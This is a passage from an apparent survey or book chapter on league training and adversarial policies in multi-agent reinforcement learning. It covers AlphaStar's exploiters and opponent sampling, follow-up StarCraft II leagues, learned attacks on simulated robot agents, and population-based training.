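| When a copy joins the pool | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating everyone in the pool in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Return to the imitation network | Never | After every copy | After a copy, with 25% probability |

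The main agents are the ones DeepMind wanted to use after training. They play 35% of their games against one another's current versions and 50% against the whole pool. The other 15% are against old copies of main agents that they can no longer beat, and against past main exploiters. If there are no such opponents, they play these games against one another's current versions as well.

A main exploiter looks for a flaw in the current main agents, while a league exploiter looks for a strategy that no agent in the pool can beat. Neither has to be hard to beat itself, so it can specialize in a risky attack that would fail against a prepared opponent. Resetting an exploiter to the imitation network makes it start a new search rather than keep refining the same attack.

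Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players. Each agent processed about 50,000 steps per second, so a main exploiter had about 22 hours, or 4 billion steps, to catch up with main agents that might have been training for weeks.

The exploiters added far more cycles to the pool than the main agents did. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three agents in which each agent beat the next in at least 70% of games. About 3,000,000 of these included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. The exploiters' larger share of the pool explains little of this difference. If each main agent contributed 80 to 100 copies, fewer than one in 10,000 trios of main agents formed a cycle, compared with about one in 40 trios that included an exploiter.

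### Choosing opponents by win rate

Fictitious self-play draws all past players equally often, which wastes many games on opponents that the learner already beats almost every time. The league instead uses prioritized fictitious self-play, which chooses opponents according to the learner's results against them. Learner A meets frozen player B with probability

P(B) = f(x_B) / (sum of f(x_C) over every player C in the pool)

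where x_B is A's current probability of beating B. The usual weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, and a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. An alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents close to the learner's own level.

Suppose the pool has three players, which the learner beats in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With p = 2, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. Dividing each weight by their total, 0.90, gives the middle row of the table.

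| Weighting | Opponent beaten 90% of the time | Opponent beaten 50% of the time | Opponent beaten 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 33% of games | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − x)² | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| x(1 − x) | 18% | 50% | 32% |

Weighting each opponent by (1 − x)², where x is the learner's win rate against it, largely solves the problem that a uniform average gives a new attack too little weight. For example, a learner might beat 999 players in a pool of 1,000 in 99% of games but beat the remaining player, a new exploiter, in only 10%. With equal weights, the exploiter would appear in one game in 1,000. With (1 − x)², it appears in 89% of games. Its share falls to 71% once the learner wins half of their games, and to 9% at a 90% win rate. The league keeps updating its win-rate estimates, so the exploiter's share will rise again if the learner forgets the defence.

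Main exploiters and struggling main agents use the weighting x(1 − x). An exploiter that has just returned to the imitation network may lose almost every game against the current main agents, and it learns little from these losses. Half of the time, and whenever its chance of winning is below 20%, a main exploiter uses this weighting to choose an opponent from the main agents' older copies. A copy that it beats half of the time receives about 25 times as much weight as one that it beats 1% of the time.

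The convergence theorems for fictitious play do not cover prioritized sampling, because the learner no longer responds to its opponents' average play. Vinyals and colleagues describe (1 − x)^p as a rough way to maximize the learner's worst result instead of its average one, but this includes only results against opponents in the pool.

### What the ablations measured

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the league in smaller experiments, using only one map and the Protoss race. These runs had a limit of 10 billion steps, while a main agent in the full run trained for about 190 billion. By default, the league in these experiments had only main agents, which split their games equally between self-play and prioritized sampling. The researchers calculated Elo ratings from games against a fixed set of test agents. On this scale, a bot that never acts has a rating of 0, and the strongest built-in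 bot tested has a rating of 603.

The main agent's rating was 1,540 in a league of only main agents, 1,693 with main exploiters added, and 1,824 with league exploiters added as well. Relative population performance, which evaluates the whole league, rose from 6% to 35% to 62% across the same three leagues. It is the expected result between two populations when each plays its equilibrium mixture from the table of results between them. Vinyals and colleagues treat it as a measure of exploitability, but it covers only the players in those two populations, not every legal strategy.

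These gains are evidence that exploiters help, although the test may have favoured agents trained with them. The test agents included 20 league exploiters from the full run, which such agents may be better prepared to face. The amount of training data may also matter. In *TStarBot-X*, which describes a smaller StarCraft II league, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) suspect that a main agent would do about as well if it replaced its games against league exploiters with the same number of games against past players. They did not test this at AlphaStar's scale.

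Another experiment compared ways of choosing opponents in a league without exploiters. It measured forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritized past players | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
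| Half current self, half prioritized past players | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone was only 21 Elo points below the mixture of self-play and training against past players, but on average it lost more than half of its games against at least one of its past versions. This weakness would not have been visible from the ratings alone. Agents trained only against past players forgot little but were much weaker.

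Human data increased strength much more than exploiters did. An agent trained without human data had a rating of 149, below the game's "very easy" bot at 418. The imitation network alone reached 936, and reinforcement learning starting from it reached only 1,020. The rating rose to 1,400 when agents were also penalized for departing from the imitation network's choices, and to 1,540 when they were sometimes rewarded for following a strategy from a recorded human game.

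Surprisingly, allowing the agent twice as many actions per minute lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,411, and removing the limit on its speed lowered it to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that a faster agent may spend more of its training on controlling units precisely and less on learning different strategies.

### Held-out strategies and fading exploiters

To test the full league against strategies from outside it, Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 validation agents separately, without exploiters. Each one followed a strategy the researchers picked from human play, such as building flying units early. The main agents counted as beating a validation agent if they won more than 80 of 160 games. According to the paper's main text, the main agents improved against the validation agents, and the graph's axis is labelled "validation strategies beaten". The graph's caption describes the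 reverse, a rising share of validation agents that beat the main agents, which must be a mistake.

This is useful evidence because the main agents did not train against these 17 validation agents. However, the validation agents were not trying to exploit the finished AlphaStar, and a main agent could lose 79 of the 160 games and still count as the winner. The validation agents' strategies were also chosen from the same human games that guided the league.

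One of the 17 strategies was the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds cannons near the opponent's base at the start of the game. According to *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the released games show people easily beating AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as this one. An agent tested against a learned version of a strategy may therefore still lose to a person who uses it.

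Vinyals and colleagues also report that main exploiters became less successful as training went on, which they interpret as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. But the exploiters may have had too little time to find flaws in stronger opponents. Huang and colleagues, who built their own version of AlphaStar's league, found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent and the rest of the league. They attribute this to the difficulty of searching the whole strategy space without guidance. It is similarly unclear whether greater robustness explains the result in *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), where new exploiters did worse against later versions of an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker.

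### How human games widen and limit the search

An agent that has learned to fight well with ground units will use flying units badly at first and lose more often, so reinforcement learning will make it less likely to try them again. To discover that flying units can work, it would have to build and use them skilfully over thousands of steps, which Vinyals and colleagues consider extremely unlikely to happen by chance. An imitation network can already build and use them, so an exploiter that starts from it can try the strategy within hours.

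The same starting point also limits what exploiters are likely to find. They have about a day to move away from human play, and the penalty for unusual actions keeps them close to it. A strategy that is rare in the recordings and hard to discover by small changes may therefore never enter the league.

This search is better suited to finding strategies humans could reach than one that starts from random play, but it can still miss some. The recordings show people trying to beat other people, so a tactic that most human opponents punish easily will be rare in them, even if AlphaStar cannot counter it. Someone who plays AlphaStar repeatedly can discover this weakness and keep using the tactic, while an exploiter has to find it within a single training period.

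### Exploiters at a smaller scale

Han and colleagues trained TStarBot-X for 33 days, using only the Zerg race and one map. AlphaStar's league processed training data about 50 times faster. When Han and colleagues copied AlphaStar's arrangement of agents, an exploiter would have needed more than 10 days to complete its full training period. With shorter periods, the exploiters could hardly catch up with the main agent, and this problem worsened as training continued. Within five days, most agents in the league were building the same few kinds of unit.

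Their solution was to give exploiters better starting points. They trained the imitation network further on six sets of human games, each showing a particular unit or strategy, and then used three new kinds of exploiter:

- A specific exploiter starts from one of these six networks and returns to it after each training period.
- An evolutionary exploiter continues from whichever earlier one does best against the main agent.
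- An adaptive evolutionary exploiter continues from an earlier one that wins 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent, or starts again if there is none.

Han and colleagues dropped league exploiters, kept ordinary main exploiters, and wrote some rules to guide the main agent, such as one for what to build after seeing enemy flying units. The new league used a much wider range of units and buildings than the copy of AlphaStar's league, which shows that its strategies were more varied. The comparison doesn't measure how much each kind of exploiter improved the main agent's results.

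A strong exploiter can also teach the main agent a bad habit. One exploiter in this league blocked the entrance to its base with buildings, then attacked with flying units. The main agent learned to build anti-air defences whenever an opponent blocked the entrance, even if it had seen no sign of flying units. This works against that exploiter, but a person could block the entrance, let the agent waste resources on anti-air defences, and attack on the ground.

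TStarBot-X won all its games against a player at diamond rank, and nine of ten against two players at master rank, the next level up. Neither master specialized in Zerg, the race they had to use, so they were not playing at their strongest. The one loss came against units called Lurkers, which attack while hidden underground. TStarBot-X built the unit that can detect them but had not learned to use it properly.

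### Giving exploiters a strategy to try

Huang and colleagues' program, ROA-Star, assigns most of its exploiters a strategy to follow. They collected 193 strategies from human games and described each by the order in which a player makes buildings and units and by what the player makes overall. During training, they measured how often the main agent won with each strategy and how accurately it followed that strategy.

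Half of the exploiters' training periods go to strategies that the main agent follows poorly. These explorative exploiters start from the imitation network and look for unfamiliar plans that could win. Another 30% go to strategies that the main agent already wins with often. These exploitative exploiters start from a copy of the main agent and look for its flaws by carrying out a familiar plan better. The remaining 20% go to ordinary exploiters with no assigned strategy. An assigned strategy stays the same until the exploiter's next reset, so the exploiter has time to learn it.

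An exploiter needs a suitable reward to learn to follow an unfamiliar build order. AlphaStar's reward measures the overall difference between the planned and actual build orders, so an agent could score well by building the common units and skipping the important ones. ROA-Star rewards each correct item only until the first mistake, then trains the agent to choose the item it missed. In tests on six little-used build orders of 16 to 20 items, exploiters with AlphaStar's reward never learned to finish any of them. With ROA-Star's method, exploiters that had built every earlier item correctly also built the last one in 50% to 80% of cases.

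ROA-Star also trains agents to infer what the opponent is building out of sight, and rewards scouting that improves this estimate. A main agent may have learned the right defence but fail to use it because it hasn't detected the attack, and better exploiters alone might not fix this.

Huang and colleagues tested each change for five days and compared the resulting main agents by their lowest win rate against any other version's main agent. That rate was 6% for their reproduction of AlphaStar, 12% with exploiters that followed randomly chosen strategies, and 21% with the targeted choices described above. Adding only the opponent-prediction and scouting methods gave 19%. Combining those methods with the targeted exploiters gave 50%, so exploiters account for only part of the gain.

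They also trained ROA-Star and their copy of AlphaStar for ten days with equal resources, then tested both main agents against every player from both leagues. AlphaStar's average win rate was 70.2%, and ROA-Star's was 84.1%. The gap was much wider against each agent's hardest opponent, where AlphaStar won 1% of its games and ROA-Star won 44%. Both agents had already trained against their own league's exploiters, so the test mainly shows that ROA-Star's league contained strong strategies that AlphaStar's lacked.

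After ROA-Star had trained for 50 days, three professional players each played 20 games against it, in two sessions a week apart. They could watch recordings during breaks, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won 12 games against one player and 10 against each of the others. It also won three of five games against herO, who was the second-ranked Protoss professional at the time.

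Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could continually beat ROA-Star. That is fair, but the agent's win rate fell as the players tried more strategies. It led all three early on, then must have lost more than half of the later games against the two who finished level with it. A longer series might have shown whether the players were discovering a lasting weakness.

### Exploiters in other games

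Exploiters can also train faster with access to their opponent's evaluation of the game. In *Minimax Exploiter*, Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023) reward an exploiter for reaching positions that score badly for the main agent in its own evaluation. They tested this in the sword-fighting game For Honor, in leagues that trained for 24 hours without human data. The new method produced 11 exploiters that beat their target at least 85% of the time, while the best runs of two other methods with hand-designed rewards produced 9. The main agent from the new league won 66% to 80% of its games against the main agents from the other leagues.

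This method depends on how accurately the main agent evaluates its own position. It might miss a flaw that this evaluation doesn't capture, because the main agent would still rate its position as winning. When Bairamian and colleagues made a Connect 4 agent rely entirely on its opponent's flawed evaluation, the agent failed to learn and lost most of its games. They therefore give the signal only a small weight and keep the ordinary reward for winning.

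Some recent leagues have no exploiters. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents race against their own past versions 75% of the time and otherwise against opponents drawn from a fixed set of 20 with different driving styles. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains drones against the latest opponent half the time and against opponents chosen by prioritized sampling the other half. These methods need less compute, but no agent is trained specifically to find new weaknesses in the current learner.

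Fixed training opponents can also affect which opponents an agent learns to beat. *Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) compares training methods for the card game Exploding Kittens. Agents that kept training against fixed outside opponents did best against a random player, a rule-based bot and two language models. But in a playoff among 20 trained agents, they finished 17.7th on average. In a larger tournament, 15% of the trios among the top 20 agents formed cycles.

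In *Learning to Contest* (2026), agents share resources and a free-rider tries to take more than its share. Training against a growing pool of learned exploiters protected the agents better than training against one fixed attacker. Higher scores mean that a new attacker could gain more, and an unprotected group scores 6. Agents trained against the pool scored 1.20 to 1.51, depending on the conditions, while those trained against the fixed attacker scored 1.90 to 2.24.

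A league with exploiters can still leave its main agent almost defenceless against a new exploiter. In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained an AlphaStar-style league for the fighting game Street Fighter II without human games. At one stage of training, the main agent on the left side was beating every right-side player in the league except the current main agent. The league also produced the highest-rated agent in their comparison. Yet when they froze its best agents and trained a new exploiter against them, the exploiter won 94% of rounds from either side. It won 88% to 97% against agents from PSRO, and 99% against an agent that had trained only against the game's built-in opponent. People also beat these agents fairly consistently, by staying in a defensive posture and using low kicks at the right moments.

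## Learned attacks on simulated robots

Li and colleagues tested their fighting-game agents by freezing them and training a new opponent against them. Gleave and colleagues introduced this kind of attack in 2019 and named the trained opponent an adversarial policy. Earlier attacks on neural networks had mostly altered the input directly, for example by changing a few pixels in an image. An attacker can rarely do that to another agent. A pedestrian, for example, cannot add noise to a self-driving car's camera image but can choose where to stand. An adversarial policy is likewise limited to the actions the game allows.

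### Turning two players into one

A two-player game of this kind has states s, actions a_α for the adversary and a_ν for the victim, a rule T that gives the probabilities of the next state s′, and a reward R_α for the adversary. If the victim always follows the same policy π_ν, the attacker can treat the victim's behaviour as part of the rules:

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν)

R′_α(s, a_α, s′) = R_α(s, a_α, a_ν, s′)

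where a_ν is a random draw from π_ν(· | s). The left-hand sides depend only on the adversary's action, so what remains is a one-player problem. The adversary maximizes the sum over all steps t of γ^t · R′_α, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Unlike in self-play, the learner does not have to chase a moving opponent.

The attacker can play unlimited games against the victim and observe its actions, but has no access to its weights or internal activity. Gleave and colleagues assume the victim is frozen, arguing that developers of safety-critical systems normally stop changing a model once they have validated it.

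### The games and the victims

The games take place in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Trapit Bansal and colleagues had created them and published trained agents, which became the victims.

| Game | Bodies | How a player wins | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Two humanoids | The runner crosses a finish line; otherwise the blocker wins | 1 runner |
| Kick and Defend | Two humanoids | The kicker gets a ball between the goalposts; otherwise the goalkeeper wins, if it stays near the goal | 3 kickers |
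| Sumo Humans | Two humanoids | A player is still standing after the other has fallen | 3 |
| Sumo Ants | Two four-legged robots | As in Sumo Humans | 4 |

Each agent senses its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The victims had trained in pairs for 680 to 1,360 million steps, each against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent. This is close to fictitious self-play, and its purpose was to make the agents robust.

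Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victims' training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. Each adversary started from scratch and received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or draw. The researchers ran the training five times against each victim and kept the best result.

### Winning from the floor

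In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of its games without standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it. The normal blocker, which had trained alongside this runner, won only 47%. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a blocker could gain at least 0.39 per game by changing its strategy, so the original pair was far from equilibrium. The adversary in Kick and Defend never stood up either.

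A sumo player loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary instead knelt in the middle of the ring and waited. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less than the best ordinary trained opponent did. The attack did poorly in Sumo Ants.

The sumo results also depend on a change to the rules. In the original game, a player who falls before the opponent touches it gets a draw. Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss, which allows an adversary to win without contact.

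### Why the victims fall

To test whether any strange opponent would have the same effect, Gleave and colleagues had the victims play one opponent that moved at random and another that exerted no force. Each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games. In Kick and Defend they won 30% to 50%, so part of the adversary's success there may come from kickers that often fail anyway.

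The researchers then replaced what the victim saw of its opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position. The table shows how often the runner in You Shall Not Pass won.

| | Against the normal blocker | Against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Runner that sees its opponent | 53% | 14% |
| Runner with its opponent's position hidden | 22% | 99% |

Seeing the opponent helps the runner against a normal blocker but badly hurts it against the adversary. No set of ratings could produce these four numbers, because the seeing runner would need a higher rating than the blind one in the first column and a lower rating in the second. Gleave and colleagues conclude that strong cycles can exist even in games that look transitive, such as those where professionals reliably beat amateurs.

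The blind runner's 99% win rate also shows that the victim was skilled enough to beat this adversary, since it only had to keep running. It lost because seeing the adversary changed how it ran.

Measurements inside the victim's network give weaker evidence. Gleave and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the network's activity during games against a normal opponent, then measured how unusual its activity was against other opponents. The adversary produced the most unusual activity, but the random opponent produced activity almost as unusual and hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend. Unfamiliarity alone therefore cannot explain the attack, and the adversary had to find the particular unfamiliar positions that make this victim fall.

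Gleave and colleagues also suggest that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what the victim observes. A victim observes 24 numbers for the positions of its opponent's joints in Sumo Humans, but only 15 in Sumo Ants, where the attack did worse. This comparison involves just two games, and the robots' bodies differ in other ways. For example, a four-legged robot is harder to topple.

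### Retraining the victim

The obvious defence is to continue training the victim against the adversary that beats it. In You Shall Not Pass, this fine-tuning cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%. However, a runner fine-tuned only against the adversary became much worse against the normal blocker. Training against both opponents greatly reduced this loss, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games, about nine points more than before fine-tuning.

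Gleave and colleagues then froze each retrained runner and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one. They lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner. They also beat the original runner, which had never trained against either kind of attack.

The defence helped somewhat, because the new adversaries had to make contact with the runner to beat it, whereas the first adversary only had to be seen. Gleave and colleagues hoped that many more rounds of retraining, with new opponents continually added to a population, would make a victim robust. Their experiment stopped after one round, so it shows that fixing one flaw is not enough, but it doesn't show how many remain.

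### What past selves did not teach

A learner that looked for the runner's flaw found it easily, but the runner's training partner had failed to find it in at least 34 times as many steps. One likely reason is that the two started from different policies. A blocker that already stands and pushes fairly well will usually lose more games if it starts to sag toward the floor, so learning by small steps keeps it upright. Gleave and colleagues describe this as a local equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by a small change. Their adversary started from a random policy, far from that equilibrium, and trained against a victim whose policy was fixed.

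Drawing more opponents from the same history would probably not have helped. The earliest versions of the blocker must have fallen over often, which may be why random flailing does not disrupt the runner, but none of them fell in a way optimized to disrupt it. AlphaStar's exploiters restart their search repeatedly, but from human-like play, which contains few deliberate contortions.

### Stronger attacks on the same victims

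In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Wu, Guo and colleagues gave the adversary extra guidance during training. It learns a model of the victim, estimates how much the victim is attending to it at each moment, and earns a bonus for small changes to the victim's observations that cause large changes in the victim's actions. This adversary won about 60% of games in You Shall Not Pass. When Wu, Guo and colleagues ran the method of Gleave and colleagues eight times, the average win rate was just over 50%, well below the published 86%. Part of the difference is that Gleave and colleagues reported the best of five runs. An attacker can keep the best run, so 86% is a fair measure of the danger, but a tester who trains only one adversary could easily underestimate that danger.

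Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, noticed that many games are not strictly zero-sum during training, because both players may be penalized for a draw or rewarded for intermediate achievements. An adversary that maximizes its own reward may then collect these rewards without hurting the victim. They instead trained the adversary to maximize its reward minus the victim's, which raised the adversary's win rate against a StarCraft II agent from 31% to 98%.

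In *Imitating Opponent to Win*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022) trained a second network to imitate the victim and gave its predictions of the victim's next move to the adversary. They also compared the attacks on the four robot games. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of games the opponent won, and the second is the percentage it won or drew.

| Game | Normal opponent | Gleave and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Imitation-based attack |
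|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 28 / 29 | 48 / 49 | 80 / 80 | 89 / 90 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 38 / 38 | 56 / 56 | 68 / 68 | 67 / 67 |
| Sumo Humans | 7 / 7 | 22 / 61 | 36 / 77 | 72 / 87 |
| Sumo Ants | 39 / 56 | 10 / 41 | 2 / 81 | 3 / 80 |

The victims were the same in every column. Someone who evaluated the Sumo Humans agent in 2019 with the oldest of these attacks would have found less than a third of the wins that a better attacker could get three years later.

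In Sumo Ants, the adversaries hardly ever won but learned to avoid losing. Guo and colleagues found that their adversary jumped to the ground before the victim could touch it, which the rules count as a draw. This trick doesn't depend on confusing the victim, whose rate of wins and draws rose only from 86% to 87% when they hid the adversary from it. Hiding the adversary raised that rate from 26% to 98% in You Shall Not Pass, but only from 2% to 24% in StarCraft II, so most of the StarCraft II adversary's success came from something other than the victim's reaction to seeing it.

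The later papers also retrained the victims. In the game You Shall Not Pass, Wu and colleagues' retrained runner beat their adversary more than 95% of the time but won only 16% of its games against a normal blocker. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing normal games into the retraining. Their runner won 59% of its games against a normal opponent, compared with 60% before retraining.

In their cross-tests, a StarCraft II agent retrained against the older attack won or drew 87% of its games against that attack, but only 4% against the newer one. An agent retrained against the newer attack won or drew 89% of its games against that attack and 99% against the older one. Bui and colleagues found the same pattern in the robot games. When a runner had retrained only against Gleave and colleagues' attack, their adversary beat it in more than half of the games. A victim's robustness thus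 depends on the strongest attacker its developers can train, and they cannot know whether someone else will train a better one.

### Attacks with less information or more advice

An adversary may be able to attack successfully with only a limited view of its opponents. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) attacked teams of predators that chase faster prey in a simple two-dimensional world. The adversary controlled the prey and saw only some of the predators. It learned a separate policy for each number of predators in view and switched between them. With parts of its view blocked at random, it reduced the predators' success to 52% of the normal level on average, and the attack still worked when it saw no predators. The comparison makes the attack look stronger than it was, because the "normal" prey moved at a fixed speed and changed direction only after collisions. The trained prey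 ran to the edge of the map at full speed and dodged from there, which is a generally good strategy for faster prey.

More recently, *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) used language models to guide the search. One model writes reward functions for the adversary, and another chooses the best of them from the results of short training runs. For Sumo Humans, the rewards include a penalty for tilting and a bonus for unbalancing the opponent. A further stage looks for moments when acting at random would harm the victim most, and trains the adversary to exploit them. Jiang and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier attacks achieved. Their search is also a little closer to a person's, since it starts from general knowledge about how to make someone fall.

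*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a third agent, which is not the victim's opponent, to carry out the attack. It also warns that when an attacker takes over one member of a cooperating team, the team may fail only because it has lost a member. In its experiments, making one member act at random severely raised the failure rate. Attacks on a team therefore need to be compared with a random baseline, as Gleave and colleagues did for their robots.

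### Whether people could do the same

The opponents in these experiments were programs, and a person could hardly control a simulated humanoid joint by joint. But some of the attacks seem much closer than others to what a person could do.

The contortions in You Shall Not Pass would be hard to discover. Lying down in front of the runner is simple, but a robot that exerts no force presumably ends up on the floor too, and it almost never won. The exact position must matter, and nothing in ordinary experience would suggest it. Copying the contortions might be easier, because the adversary trained with the method of Gleave and colleagues was mostly performing a fixed routine, which is easier to learn than a skill that depends on fast reactions. When Bui and colleagues hid the runner from the blockers, this adversary's win rate fell only from 56% to 48%, while the normal blocker's fell from 38%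 to 1%.

Several of the other attacks are plans that a person could think of in a few minutes: kneeling and letting the opponent charge, lying where the runner will trip, leaving the ring early to get a draw, or running away to the edge. Self-play had not prepared the victims for these either, so the strategies it misses include ones that people could easily find.

The experiments cannot show whether very strong agents also have such gaps, because the simulated humanoids were clumsy. A person controlling the same body could have beaten them without a trick. Physical game robots can also be weak players. In *KlaskTron* (2026), a robot trained for a tabletop game won one of ten games against a recreational player, and often lost because it missed the ball by about a centimetre. A human opponent has little reason to search for a hidden flaw in an agent this weak. Later researchers therefore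 applied the same method to Go programs that no human could beat in normal play.

Humanoid robots have improved since 2019, and newer training methods restrict how they can move. *RoboStriker* (2026) trains boxing robots by neural fictitious self-play over a compressed set of movements learned from predefined boxing motions. *X-Box* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses policy-space response oracles, and its fighters choose from 17 commands, such as a left hook, a step or a dodge, which a separate controller carries out. *X-Box* won 97.6% of more than 16,000 simulated bouts against the best earlier method, but it also has a different movement controller, so the result does not isolate the effect of the stored population.

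Restricting the moves keeps training focused on what a human boxer might do and stops the robots from flailing uselessly. It also prevents training opponents from curling up on the floor or kneeling in the middle of the ring unless the designers included those movements. A person in the ring, or a robot with a different controller, could still do either.

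## Population-based training as a defence against new attackers

Retraining the simulated runner against one adversary left it vulnerable to new ones, so Gleave and colleagues suggested training against a growing population of opponents instead. Researchers often call this population-based training, but the term first referred to a way of tuning neural networks in which weak learners copy strong ones. This copying reduces the variety that a defence against new attackers needs.

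### Copying the best learners

Training depends on settings that the network does not learn, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network. Researchers usually look for good settings by repeating the whole run many times. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed a method that finds them during a single run.

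1. Start a population of learners, each with random network weights and random settings.
2. Let each one train separately, and measure its performance regularly.
3. After a minimum period, which was 1 to 10 million steps for game-playing agents, rank the learners. Any learner in the bottom 20% discards its own weights and settings and copies those of a randomly chosen learner in the top 20%.
4. Multiply each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8 at random, and resume training.
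5. At the end, keep the best learner.

On 15 tasks in simulated 3D environments, a population of 40 learners averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for 40 learners that kept their initial settings. Populations of 10 or fewer gave erratic results on Atari games, and increasing the population beyond 20 to 40 brought diminishing returns. The other tests included machine translation and image generation. These results concern tuning and don't show whether an agent has met many opponents' strategies.

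Jaderberg and colleagues also drew family trees for two of their populations. In each, all the final learners descended from a single initial learner, although several other lines had survived for a long time. When one learner copies another, its own line can end and no new line begins. Changing the copy's settings affects how it will learn but not the policy it starts from. Copying only the settings would preserve each learner's policy, but in their tests this worked less well than copying both the settings and the policy.

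Copying can also remove a strategy that the population needs. Suppose ten agents play rock-paper-scissors, with five always throwing rock, three paper and two scissors. Paper has the best average result and scissors the worst, so the two scissors players copy the paper players. Rock is now worst, and after three more rounds of copying all ten agents throw paper. Anyone who throws scissors then beats the whole population. Real learners keep training between copies and might rediscover scissors, but the copying rule does not ensure that the population keeps it.

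The rule also favours short-term gains, because it compares learners only on their current performance. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that good hand-made schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training, and that networks trained by the original method end up performing worse than those trained on such a schedule.

An agent practising an unfamiliar strategy could suffer in the same way, if a better-scoring policy replaces it before the practice pays off.

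### Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) combined copying with training against many opponents. The agents played a version of the video game Quake III Arena in which two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to their starting point. A population of 30 agents learned from the screen image and game points, playing about 450,000 five-minute games on randomly generated maps.

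For each game, the system picked one agent at random and three more according to skill. A candidate's weight was

exp(−(p − 0.5)² / (2σ²)), with σ = 1/6

where p is the first agent's predicted chance of beating the candidate, calculated from their Elo ratings. An even match has a weight of 1, a 67% chance of winning gives 0.61, and a 90% chance gives 0.06. The system then split the four agents into two teams at random, so each agent had to cope with varied teammates as well as varied opponents.

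Copying also relied on the ratings. The system regularly used two agents' ratings to predict the result of a match between two copies of one and two copies of the other. The paper's wording is unclear, but its 70% threshold presumably means that the weaker agent copied the stronger if the stronger had at least a 70% chance of winning. Each copied setting then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%.

The agents' rewards evolved too. A game's result comes only after 4,500 actions, which is too infrequent to guide learning, so each agent had its own reward or penalty for each of 13 events, such as picking up a flag. Reinforcement learning maximized these internal rewards, while copying favoured the reward schemes of agents that won. The reward for picking up the flag started large and shrank during training. The reward for tagging opponents and the penalty for letting them capture a flag both doubled.

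Agents trained by self-play learned nothing when their only reward was the final result. The table compares the other versions on an opponent-free variant of the game, in which two copies of an agent fetch flags together.

| Version | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with the game's standard points | 9 |
| Population with standard points | 14 |
| Population with evolved rewards | 23 |
| The same, with a network that works on two timescales | 37 |

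Training in a population raised the score from 9 to 14, but it changed both the agents' partners and their settings, so either change could explain the gain. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the full game, the final version reached an Elo rating of nearly 1,600, while self-play with standard points peaked below the rating of strong human players.

These results show that the method produces strong agents, but it is poorly suited to preserving specialists. Suppose one agent can beat the population's leader but loses to everyone else. Its low rating will predict an easy win for the leader, so the matchmaker will rarely pair them. The specialist will also soon copy a better-rated agent and lose its attack. AlphaStar's league avoids this by using measured results between each pair of players and giving exploiters a separate role. Jaderberg and colleagues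 list difficulty maintaining diversity as a limitation of their method. Two professional game testers also eventually learned to beat the agents consistently on one fixed map.

### One agent against many opponents

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested whether a larger population protects an agent from new attackers. One agent, the protagonist, trains against n opponents that share the same network design and goal and differ only in the random seed that determines their initial weights. Training alternates between improving the opponents against a fixed protagonist and improving the protagonist against all the fixed opponents. The method involves no copying. Every opponent trains for as many steps as the protagonist, so the total is n + 1 times the protagonist's training.

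Population-based training is meant to help because self-play can settle into a local equilibrium, as probably happened to the simulated robots, whereas opponents that start from different weights may settle on different strategies. A later attacker will learn in much the same way as these opponents, so its strategy will probably resemble one the protagonist has already trained against.

To test this, Czempin and Gleave trained five protagonists for 25 million steps in each condition. They froze each one and trained three new adversaries against it for up to 50 million steps, with the same attack Gleave and colleagues had used on the robots. They did the same with agents trained by self-play.

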